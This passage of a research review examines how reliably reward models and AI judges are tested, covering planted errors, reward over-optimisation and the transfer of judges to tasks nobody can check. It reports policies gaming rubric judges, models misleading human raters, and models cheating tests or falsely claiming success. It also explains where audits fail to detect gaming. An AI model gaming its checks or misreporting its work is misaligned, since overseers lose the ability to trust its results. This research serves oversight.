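When judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty runs whose final answer the planted error had left unchanged, so $\Delta$ was −0.01. Without the subtraction in $\Delta$, a tester would have credited these judges with finding more than half of the planted errors. When judges could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the hospital system's replies, they flagged only 6% of the correct runs, and $\Delta$ rose to 0.75.

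### Convincing fakes with a narrow range

Even if nobody can tell an AI system's planted flaws from real ones, the mix of flaws can still be wrong. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write the kind of faulty programs that beginners write, for 37 exercises from a university course. They then combined 196 programs from the best-performing model, Claude Sonnet 4, with 205 from real students, and two annotators judged them without knowing the source of each.

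The annotators took 83.7% of the model's programs for student work, and rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' own (4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). The 83.7% would mean more if the study had also reported how often annotators recognised real student programs, since someone who calls almost everything human would get a similar figure. The plausibility ratings don't have this problem, and they point the same way. But the errors were of different kinds:

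| Kind of error | Students' programs (%) | Model's programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9 | 46.4 |
| Boundary, such as stopping one item early | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| Misunderstood task | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Wrong use of a built-in method | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Variable scope, data type or endless loop | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Other, including several errors at once | 28.3 | 7.1 |

Faulty conditions and boundary errors make up 68% of the model's mistakes and 37% of the students'. A judge that found 90% of these two kinds and 30% of the rest would catch 71% of the model's mistakes and 52% of the students'. Those detection rates are invented, but the mixes of mistakes are measured, and the difference in mix produces the 19-point gap.

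The range of flaws is narrow partly because the team asked the models for programs that compile and contain exactly one error. Most planted-flaw tests have the same requirement, since a tester wants to know which flaw the judge should find. Keramati and colleagues think annotators rated the model's programs as more plausible because each contained a single, recognisable misconception. If so, picking the flaws that look most realistic would make the overall mix less realistic.

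In the hospital study, judges who saw the full record of a run found 99% of the planted unit errors and 98% of the wrong-patient errors, but only 49% of the cases where the agent misreported a value from the patient's record. They found 84% of all the planted errors. Ghafouri planted up to 60 errors of each of eight types, and there is no reason to think that real agents make them in those proportions. If misreported values made up half of all real errors and the other types kept their relative shares, the same judges would find about 70%.

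Ghafouri left naturally occurring errors to future work, but the study includes limited evidence on them. A rule-based checker found that 25% of 1,260 unaltered runs broke at least one rule. Most often the agent had skipped a laboratory check, placed a wrong order or reported an action that it never submitted. The hospital benchmark's own grader had accepted 587 of these runs, and the checker flagged nine of those. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. The nearest planted error deletes the laboratory check but keeps the order, so the test did not include the one error that the grader is known to have accepted in practice.

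The proportion of faulty runs matters too. Ghafouri's judges saw more than twice as many faulty runs as correct ones. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right, and at 5% the share would be 63%.

### Errors planted in research papers

The studies closest to the laboratory's problem plant errors in scientific work. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, pick out the key claims of papers from a machine learning conference and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. They kept 713 altered papers, each with one error. Five models then searched for the errors, each returning up to ten suspect passages for each paper. The table lists how often one of those passages contained the error.

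| Model searching for errors | Errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro (% found) | Errors planted by GPT-5 (% found) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3 | 28.3 |
| Grok 4 | 25.9 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 13.6 |

All five models found fewer of GPT-5's errors. Xi and colleagues can't say whether GPT-5 writes subtler errors or was stricter in removing easy ones, because each model filtered its own. On a first check, GPT-5 discarded 81% of its valid errors as too easy, while Gemini discarded 16%. Each model then searched for its own remaining errors, and the team removed those it found. GPT-5 found 726 of its 1,358 (53%), and the benchmark kept only errors from the other 632.

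Because the filter removes errors that a strong model can find, GPT-5's score of 39.1% on the whole benchmark is a poor guide to how many errors it would find in ordinary papers. The score does show that leading models of 2025 usually missed certain errors that invalidate a paper's claims. Human reviewers checked a sample of 118 of the benchmark's errors and judged 110 to be valid scientific errors.

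Xi and colleagues also explain why they didn't use real mistakes. Authors who withdraw a paper often don't say exactly what was wrong with it. Many withdrawn papers never went through peer review, so they may contain other errors, and a judge that flags one of them will look mistaken. Critical comments on public forums can rest on misreadings. Finding and confirming real errors by hand is slow.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used both planted and real flaws in *Beyond Imitation*. Their Contradiction Benchmark contains 1,164 contradictions that language models planted in 257 papers from AI conferences. Another model mapped each paper's argument so that the team could plant contradictions at different distances from its main claims. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review identified the contradiction. The team's reviewing system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about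 four times as many as the next-best system. Every system did worse on contradictions further from the main claims.

They then ran the same four systems on papers withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv and compared the reviews with the authors' stated reasons for withdrawing them.

| Reviewing system | Raised a similar problem (%) | Identified the exact error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 26.1 | 16.1 |
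| AgentReview | 18.5 | 5.7 |
| AI Reviewer | 13.7 | 9.0 |
| LLM-Review | 5.2 | 2.4 |

All four did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Teo and colleagues suggest that planted errors are generally easier to detect. In a small audit of 50 planted contradictions, human raters found that 34% didn't flow from the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

However, the comparison changes more than the origin of the error. The systems were built to review machine learning papers, while most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, so some of the drop may come from the change of field. Vague retraction notes also lowered the systems' scores. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 had a flaw, and a review that questioned the correctness of Lemma 9 did not count as an exact match. The withdrawn papers are probably also a hard sample, since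 their authors had already missed the errors, whereas McAleese and colleagues' real bugs were an easy one. The drop from over 70% to 26% is therefore good evidence that planted errors can make a judge look better than it is, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

### Errors planted in research proposals

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested almost exactly what the laboratory wants from its reward model. A language model reconstructed experiment proposals from prominent machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, such as letting a method see test data or tuning one method more than its rival. The median proposal had about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of them. Other models checked that the original was faithful to the paper, that the edit changed the experiment itself, that a reader could detect the flaw from the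 text alone, and that nothing in the wording gave the flaw away. The team then removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which left 1,858.

The models had to pick the sounder of two proposals. They saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times to score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and its Fable 5 did about as well. The order of the proposals had a large effect on some models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of individual comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

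When a model got just one order right, it usually still gave the right reason. The more capable models named the planted flaw in more than 86% of such cases, which is evidence against the worry that they only sense an edit. In many failures, models noticed the problem but excused it because the practice was common or because the proposal described it openly. One preferred a design that leaked information to the method under test because the design disclosed the leak, while the sound proposal left the procedure unspecified. Similarly, in nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the hospital judges acknowledged that the agent's figure contradicted the patient's record.

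Ebadian and colleagues consider their scores optimistic, and one of their experiments supports this. A reward model normally scores one response at a time, without a nearly identical version beside it to show where to look. When models rated each proposal alone, the sound version got the higher rating 4 to 19 percentage points less often than it won direct comparisons, depending on the model. Opus 5 remained the best at 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Models scored higher on hard pairs when told that one proposal had a flaw, and higher still when told the type of flaw, but a judge of real proposals gets neither hint.

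The benchmark's answer key is imperfect too. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, and the team estimates from their verdicts that 86% of the benchmark's pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Reviewers confirmed the flaw in only 66% of the pairs that all three of the strongest models in an earlier round had failed. So some of the models' apparent mistakes on the hardest pairs may be defensible answers.

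*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses real AI safety proposals with no planted flaws. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the dataset keeps only labels in which they reported strong confidence. On the remaining 92 pairs, human researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, while Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

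The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between 78% on planted flaws and 60% on real proposals to realism alone.

| | Tampered ML | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,858 | 92 |
| What differs within a pair | One planted flaw | The whole proposal |
| Right answer | The unaltered version | The version experienced researchers prefer |
| Score from guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Pairs removed | Easy for models | Researchers not strongly confident |

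If each order is counted separately, guessing scores 50% on both tests and the best models score 86% to 88% on Tampered ML. This makes the gap even wider but no easier to interpret, because a judge could be excellent at spotting invalid experiments and still disagree with researchers about which valid experiment is worth running. Baig and colleagues ask the model to identify the proposal that researchers prefer, which can depend on importance, feasibility or fashion as well as soundness. If the researchers share a misconception, a judge that avoids it loses points. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is also compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 70%.

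The TASTE result is still a warning, because the laboratory wants a ranking of proposals, which is closer to what TASTE measures than to spotting planted flaws. Fable 5 scored well on planted flaws but not on TASTE.

### What a pass and a failure establish

A test can expose a weakness even if its planted flaws don't represent real ones. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) generated engineering problems from templates that compute every intermediate value, and built automatic checks for models' worked solutions. They tested the checks on 60 solutions with a correct final answer and a misstated rule planted in the reasoning. The rule-based checks flagged none of them, and four language-model judges labelled at most about a third as errors. Even without knowing how common misstated rules are, we can conclude that these checks can't certify a derivation.

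Tests on real answers led to the same conclusion. Domain experts labelled each step of 300 model solutions, and the automatic checks found only 36% of the steps the experts had marked as flawed in correct answers. That figure is close to the result on planted errors, but the match may be a coincidence because the real flaws were of several kinds and the checks were used in combination.

When a reward model misses a planted flaw, the miss is less informative if the planted change isn't really a flaw, as in perhaps one in seven Tampered ML pairs. Misses also can't show how often the model would miss flaws in ordinary work if the tester kept only flaws that a strong model had missed, as in FLAWS, or had contractors write bugs to defeat a critic. But a confirmed miss still shows the tester one kind of flaw that the reward model lets through, and the tester can look for it in real work.

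Passing such a test justifies a much weaker conclusion. Gull and colleagues also hid 20 defective templates among the 150 that their experts were reviewing. Three experts reviewed each defective template and rejected it in all 60 readings, so they were clearly paying attention. If the 20 defects were a random sample of their kind, the experts would very probably catch at least 86% of such defects. If that kind made up 60% of all real defects, we could conclude only that the experts very probably catch at least 52% overall, because they could be missing all the others.

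Planting more kinds of flaw gives a stronger guarantee, but only for flaws that the tester can recognise. FLAWS and Tampered ML both require errors that a reader can detect from the text, which excludes a coherent, well-designed proposal that is wrong about how AI models behave. A tester who shares the mistaken belief can't plant it as a flaw. A physicist in 1880 could have planted faulty algebra and mismatched units in a paper on the aether, but a reward model that found all these errors would still have missed that the aether doesn't exist.

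## What happens when a model is trained against a reward model that passed?

The tests described so far measure a reward model on outputs collected beforehand. Training a policy against the reward model shifts the policy's outputs towards whatever scores highly, so an accurate test result can become misleading after a few hundred training steps.

Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are bad. The reward model approves everything, and it scores each bad output above every good one. If the laboratory checks outputs at random, the reward model's approval is right 99% of the time. The laboratory then has the policy write 100 answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-n sampling, is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. It returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the 100 is bad, which happens with probability

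$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With 10 answers per request the figure is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%.

The random sample gave the correct error rate but did not show where the errors fell in the ranking. Selection makes bad answers 63 times as common as they were in the test, so the laboratory should have counted each error it found 63 times. It could have discovered this by checking the answers that best-of-100 returns, if it had a checker. Rarer flaws are harder to find. If one output in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 300 contains no bad outputs 97% of the time, yet the top-ranked of 10,000 answers is still bad 63% of the time. Training can also produce outputs that the original policy would almost never have written, and reweighting cannot account for these because the test has no results for them.

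### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimised a policy against each one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

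They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.16, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1, and by $d = 5$ the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per request, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

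Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty, which developers add to limit over-optimization of the reward model, did not raise the peak gold score. It acted like stopping training early, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

The fall in the gold score also shows that the reward model's errors were not just independent noise added to the true quality, with both normally distributed. If they were, a higher score would always mean a better answer on average. With equal amounts of noise and true variation, for example, an answer scoring 2 points above average would be 1 point better than average. Optimisation would then give smaller gains than the scores suggested, but it would never make answers worse on average.

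The gold model had learned from human preferences, so the experiment measures how far a copy departs from the gold model, but not any misconceptions the gold model learned from people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far developers can optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

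$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between responses, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given request. If $p$ is 0.01, then 3,000 comparisons support a $K$ of about 4.1, and 300,000 support about 8.7. A hundred times the data roughly doubles the safe amount of optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gold score grew with the data much as the formula predicts, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

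If a laboratory's comparisons all concerned programs and its requests all concerned research proposals, $p$ would be zero and the formula would allow no gain. That is too pessimistic, because the formula treats the qualities of different responses as unrelated, while real reward models generalise from one response to another. The formula is too optimistic in another way, because it assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality apart from random errors.

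### Similar test scores, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores by training the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each. Both runs used the same training requests, algorithm, settings, length penalty and comparison responses, so only the reward model differed. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and conversation, while the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

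| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Right verdict, unsound reason, Qwen3-14B (%) | Right verdict, unsound reason, RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the reward model gave a reason that didn't match a reference explanation. In the paper's illustration, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers a kind reply, but only because the reply uses bullet points. This counts as a success on the benchmark, but a policy trained against that reward model can learn to write bullet points.

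Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policy (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). The share of cases with both a correct verdict and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This is promising but rests on a handful of reward models, some of which the team had trained to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. For two of the benchmarks it worked backwards from the known answer, which an uncheckable task doesn't have. Lineage may also explain part of the difference between the two runs, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy and Malik and colleagues found that shared lineage helped in training.

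Some benchmarks may predict training results better than others. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired responses that people rated as similarly accurate and helpful, but only one response in each pair suited the particular user. They ranked six reward models on this benchmark and on two older sets of personal preferences, then used each model to choose the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the benchmark ranking matched the ranking of results exactly.

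| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with training results |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The new benchmark did best, but a random ordering of six models would reach its 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The comparison also favored it, because Ma and colleagues graded the trained policies on the benchmark's own questions, using an AI judge that saw each user's criteria. At most, the results suggest that a test resembling the later use predicts performance there somewhat better.

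### Comparing with a stronger judge

In 2026, several teams looked for the same rise and fall on open-ended questions. They used *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for each request. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on medical and scientific questions with either a weak reward model, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they tested both reward models on the untrained policy's answers against the majority vote of three frontier models. During training, they counted how many of the criteria that the reward model had newly marked as met all three frontier models judged unmet.

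| Reward model | Field | Agreement with panel before training (%) | New credits the whole panel rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the policy's new gains in medicine. Typically the reward model had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. Still, the test before training did identify the safer reward model. The reward models' scores on that test differed by 9 to 16 points, whereas the two that Lai and colleagues compared differed by less than a point.

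Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a different stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy climbed to 72%, while Sonnet's peaked at 31% at step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the judge would shift the whole curve, not cause a decline, but they can't rule out that the judge's errors changed as the policy did.

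To counter this, they ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the largest model's score on science questions late in training from 50% to 57%, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak. The stronger judge would have been a better training signal, but it costs 20 times as much, so they used it only every 20 steps.

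### Why the effect is worse without a checker

These declines were visible because each team had a second measure that it trusted more than the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the difficulty as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The score $J$ combines the true quality of a response, the judge's biases $B$ and random error. On a checkable task, developers can measure $r_{\text{true}}$ separately and stop when it falls. On an uncheckable task they see only $J$, which rises whether training improves the answers or exploits the biases. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the reward model's own score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so developers who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop.

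A stronger judge can help, but its preference depends on the criteria it is given. When judging by the rubric, the panel's models preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the stronger reward model on 86% of requests. When judging overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

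Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When this gap stops closing, the policy has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But in the medical run where judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy, the signal kept improving to the end, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

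Developers could ask people to judge the work instead, but people can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 35 people judge answers about long stories in three minutes each, and 10 students judge programs in ten minutes each. The judges saw work from models before and after preference training, without knowing which was which. Preference training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the work was correct.

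| Task and training signal | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest unit tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original code. The reward models for the story questions never received the story, and the policy received such a short excerpt that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable. When they reran the setting that used the general reward model, with a newer language model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, but they found that the original code also cut off about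 a third of the coding prompts.

This criticism makes the story results weak evidence about ordinary preference training. But the faulty setup does resemble an uncheckable task, because the reward model had to judge arguments without the facts that would settle them, as it would with many research proposals. Even this reading has only mixed support. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again with the newer model, that model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose.

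Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain after such training to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, since training has removed the others. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. If the research concerns whether an AI system is safe to release, that may happen only after the release.

### When a policy can tell which tasks have a checker

In his 2023 talk, Leike described a plan in which AI assistants help people judge harder and harder tasks. He said a system might become better than its developers at telling which tasks they can really judge, and exploit the ones they can't. He suggested checking some of the assistant's work at random, but did not know how developers would reliably tell which tasks they could judge.

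This could happen without the system planning it. Suppose a lab trains one policy both on programs, scored by unit tests, and on research proposals, scored by a reward model that favors confident claims. Overselling raises the score on proposals but not on programs. The policy can learn to use the type of task to decide whether to oversell, and then even a perfect record on programs would not be evidence of how it writes proposals.

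Wen and colleagues' study suggests that a policy can learn what a check covers. Training rewarded the policy when its programs passed the two easiest unit tests. Afterwards, its incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that the human judges wrote, which it had never seen, while the untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. A model may also recognize a test from small clues. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that reveals the test to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". They also cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers could measure these rates only because they knew that the tasks had no honest solution.

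A policy can spoil a test even if it doesn't recognize checkable tasks perfectly. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of checkable tasks, misclassifies 20% of uncheckable tasks as checkable, and games every task it classifies as uncheckable. The laboratory will find gaming on 10% of checkable tasks, while the rate on uncheckable tasks is 80%. If the policy identifies 99% of checkable tasks, the laboratory will find gaming on only 1% of them.

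Random audits can deter gaming where a verdict is available but too expensive to obtain every time. Let $q$ be the chance of an audit, $c$ the chance that an audit catches the gaming, $g$ the reward gained by gaming undetected and $L$ the penalty when caught. Gaming lowers the expected reward if

$$qcL > (1 - qc)\,g$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 20, auditing 5% of tasks is enough if audits always catch the gaming. If they catch it half the time, the laboratory must audit about 10%. It should choose the tasks after the policy has answered, so that nothing in the request can reveal which ones will be audited.

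On an uncheckable task $c$ is zero, so no rate of auditing and no penalty is large enough. The laboratory can hide which checkable tasks it will check by choosing them at random, but it can't hide which tasks are checkable. If the policy can tell proposals from programs, the laboratory could audit every program and still learn nothing about the proposals.

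## Can the transfer itself be tested?

A laboratory can't measure how well its reward model ranks research proposals, but it can simulate the problem with tasks whose answers are known. It treats the answers as unknown, predicts how well the reward model will do, and then checks the prediction. Researchers have done this by leaving out a whole field, leaving out the hard problems, waiting for answers that arrive late, or keeping experts' answers from non-experts.

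### Leaving out one field

In *leave-one-field-out* testing, the tester has verdicts in several fields, trains or adjusts the reward model on all but one, measures it on the one left out, and repeats this for each field. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes such a test of a model that judges whether an AI agent has followed a policy. The five fields included shopping, maps and Reddit. The model was right about 93% of the time in the fields it had trained on, and 90.8% on average in the field left out.

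The loss is small, but the sample is only five fields, however many cases each one contains. If transfer fails in a share $f$ of all fields, five fields drawn at random will all show success with probability $(1-f)^5$, which is still 5% when $f$ is 45%. Five successes therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that transfer fails in nearly half of all fields. To show with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 5% of fields, the tester would need 59 successes in a row.

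*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports a larger test on *calibration*. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be correct are correct. AI judges tend to be overconfident, and developers often repair this by fitting a correction on cases with known answers. One correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every probability by the same number. Dividing by 2 turns 95% into 81%.

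Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted in one field still works in another. They used 13 judges and eight fields, from school mathematics to summarising conversations, which gave 1,176 transfers. In the main experiment, fitting the temperature on seven fields and applying it to the eighth improved the judges' probabilities almost as much, on average, as fitting it on 16 labelled answers from the eighth field. But the transferred temperature made the probabilities worse than no correction in 17% of cases, compared with 9% for the temperature fitted on the 16 labelled answers.

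They also looked for a way to predict which transfers would fail. They tested the difference between the two fields in how often the answers were correct. Its correlation with failure was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. These estimates are rough because each field had only 40 questions. Even a good predictor of this kind couldn't be used for research proposals, because measuring it requires verdicts on answers in the new field.

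Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new field without verdicts from it, unless it makes assumptions about that field. Suppose two new fields look identical to the judge, but 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Without verdicts, any method must give the same probability in both fields, so it is at least 25 points off in one of them.

A high score in the field left out of training can also mislead. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets for reward models, as stand-ins for the transfer to hard-to-measure work, which they couldn't test. A reward model trained on Python programming judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. They call such results misleading because their reward models tended to prefer whichever response was more predictable as ordinary internet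 text, which partly explains the high scores. On requests that offered $100 for an incorrect answer, the reward models often judged the responses wrongly. The 84% correctly measured accuracy on history questions, but it didn't show that the reward model was judging how well a response followed instructions.

### From easy problems to hard ones

A tester can also stay within one field and treat its hard problems as uncheckable. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems from the three easiest of five difficulty levels, then used them to score attempts at problems from all five. The reward models helped, especially on the two hardest levels. A policy with 34 billion parameters solved 46.0% of 500 test problems by majority vote over 256 attempts, and 52.5% when a reward model scored 1,024 attempts. The numbers of attempts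 differ, and the 500 problems include easy ones, so the gain is only a rough guide to transfer.

Sun and colleagues then trained a smaller policy against such a reward model. Although people had supervised only the easy problems, the policy could do better than policies trained on all five levels, whether those were trained to imitate solutions or rewarded for correct final answers. This is the most direct evidence that a reward model can be useful on problems harder than those it learned from. However, the hard problems were competition mathematics with short answers that the team could check.

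Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran a similar test on models that answer questions. They measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or on none, and calculated

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the gain from training on hard questions a model also gets from training on easy ones. If training on hard questions raises accuracy on hard questions from 50% to 60% and training on easy ones raises it to 58%, the figure is 80%. They usually found between 70% and 100% on four sets of questions, ranging from primary-school science to college physics. They think easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, but warn that transfer may decline when the gap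 in difficulty is large enough.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined that decline in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They rated each question's difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on it, using a formula with the same form as Bradley-Terry but with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two scores. They divided each of six question sets into ten levels, trained a model on one level and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, and sometimes it left the model worse than before. On one large exam benchmark, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby levels, but their performance fell quickly from the middle of the range upwards.

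Part of the disagreement is about what counts as hard. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for language models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. Many questions that earlier studies called hard because of school grade or length may therefore have been easy for a model. A laboratory that tests its reward model on problems people find hard may also be using many that are easy for a model.

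Uncheckable tasks may also differ from checkable ones in ways other than difficulty. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too clean because they contained nothing more noticeable to the model than truth. They tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal state, including one trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's verdicts matched the statements' political leaning better than the facts.

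In another test, the team mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident in the value judgements as in the arithmetic. The team could see these failures because they had the right labels, and they warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use.

Some tests come closer to open-ended work by using tasks without a firm answer key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes policies trained on ordinary medical, financial and legal requests and tested mostly on requests labelled hard. The main judge on the hard requests was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, so this design measures how well training transfers to that model's judgments.

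### Answers that come late and answers from experts

Some questions can't be answered when a judge considers them but can be answered later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends. A laboratory could give its reward model pairs of proposals for such studies, ask which is better, and compare its choices with the studies' results. Of the four rehearsals, this is the closest to the real task, because nobody knew the results when the proposals were written.

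The wait for answers can be long. A test of physicists' opinions about the aether in 1880 would have had to wait seven years for the Michelson-Morley experiment and 25 for Einstein's theory. By the time the answers arrive, the laboratory will probably have replaced the reward model. Bowkis and colleagues propose using weaker models whose training data ends earlier, because more research has been completed since then. The laboratory then gets results now, but for an old model, and must assume that they carry over to the new one.

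The answers may also have leaked into the models' training data. Kordi and colleagues couldn't guarantee that their test questions were absent from it, and they say that ruling this out would take questions collected after the training data of every tested model ends. Research results often circulate as drafts and talks before publication, so even results published after that cutoff may have been in the training data.

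Researchers also carry out only some proposals, usually the ones they like, so the pairs that get settled may not be representative. Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs of proposals, and two years later research has settled 60 of them. If the model was right on 48 of the 60, its accuracy on the settled pairs is 80%, but its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. Even a good study can fail to find anything, so results are an imperfect measure of how good the proposal was.

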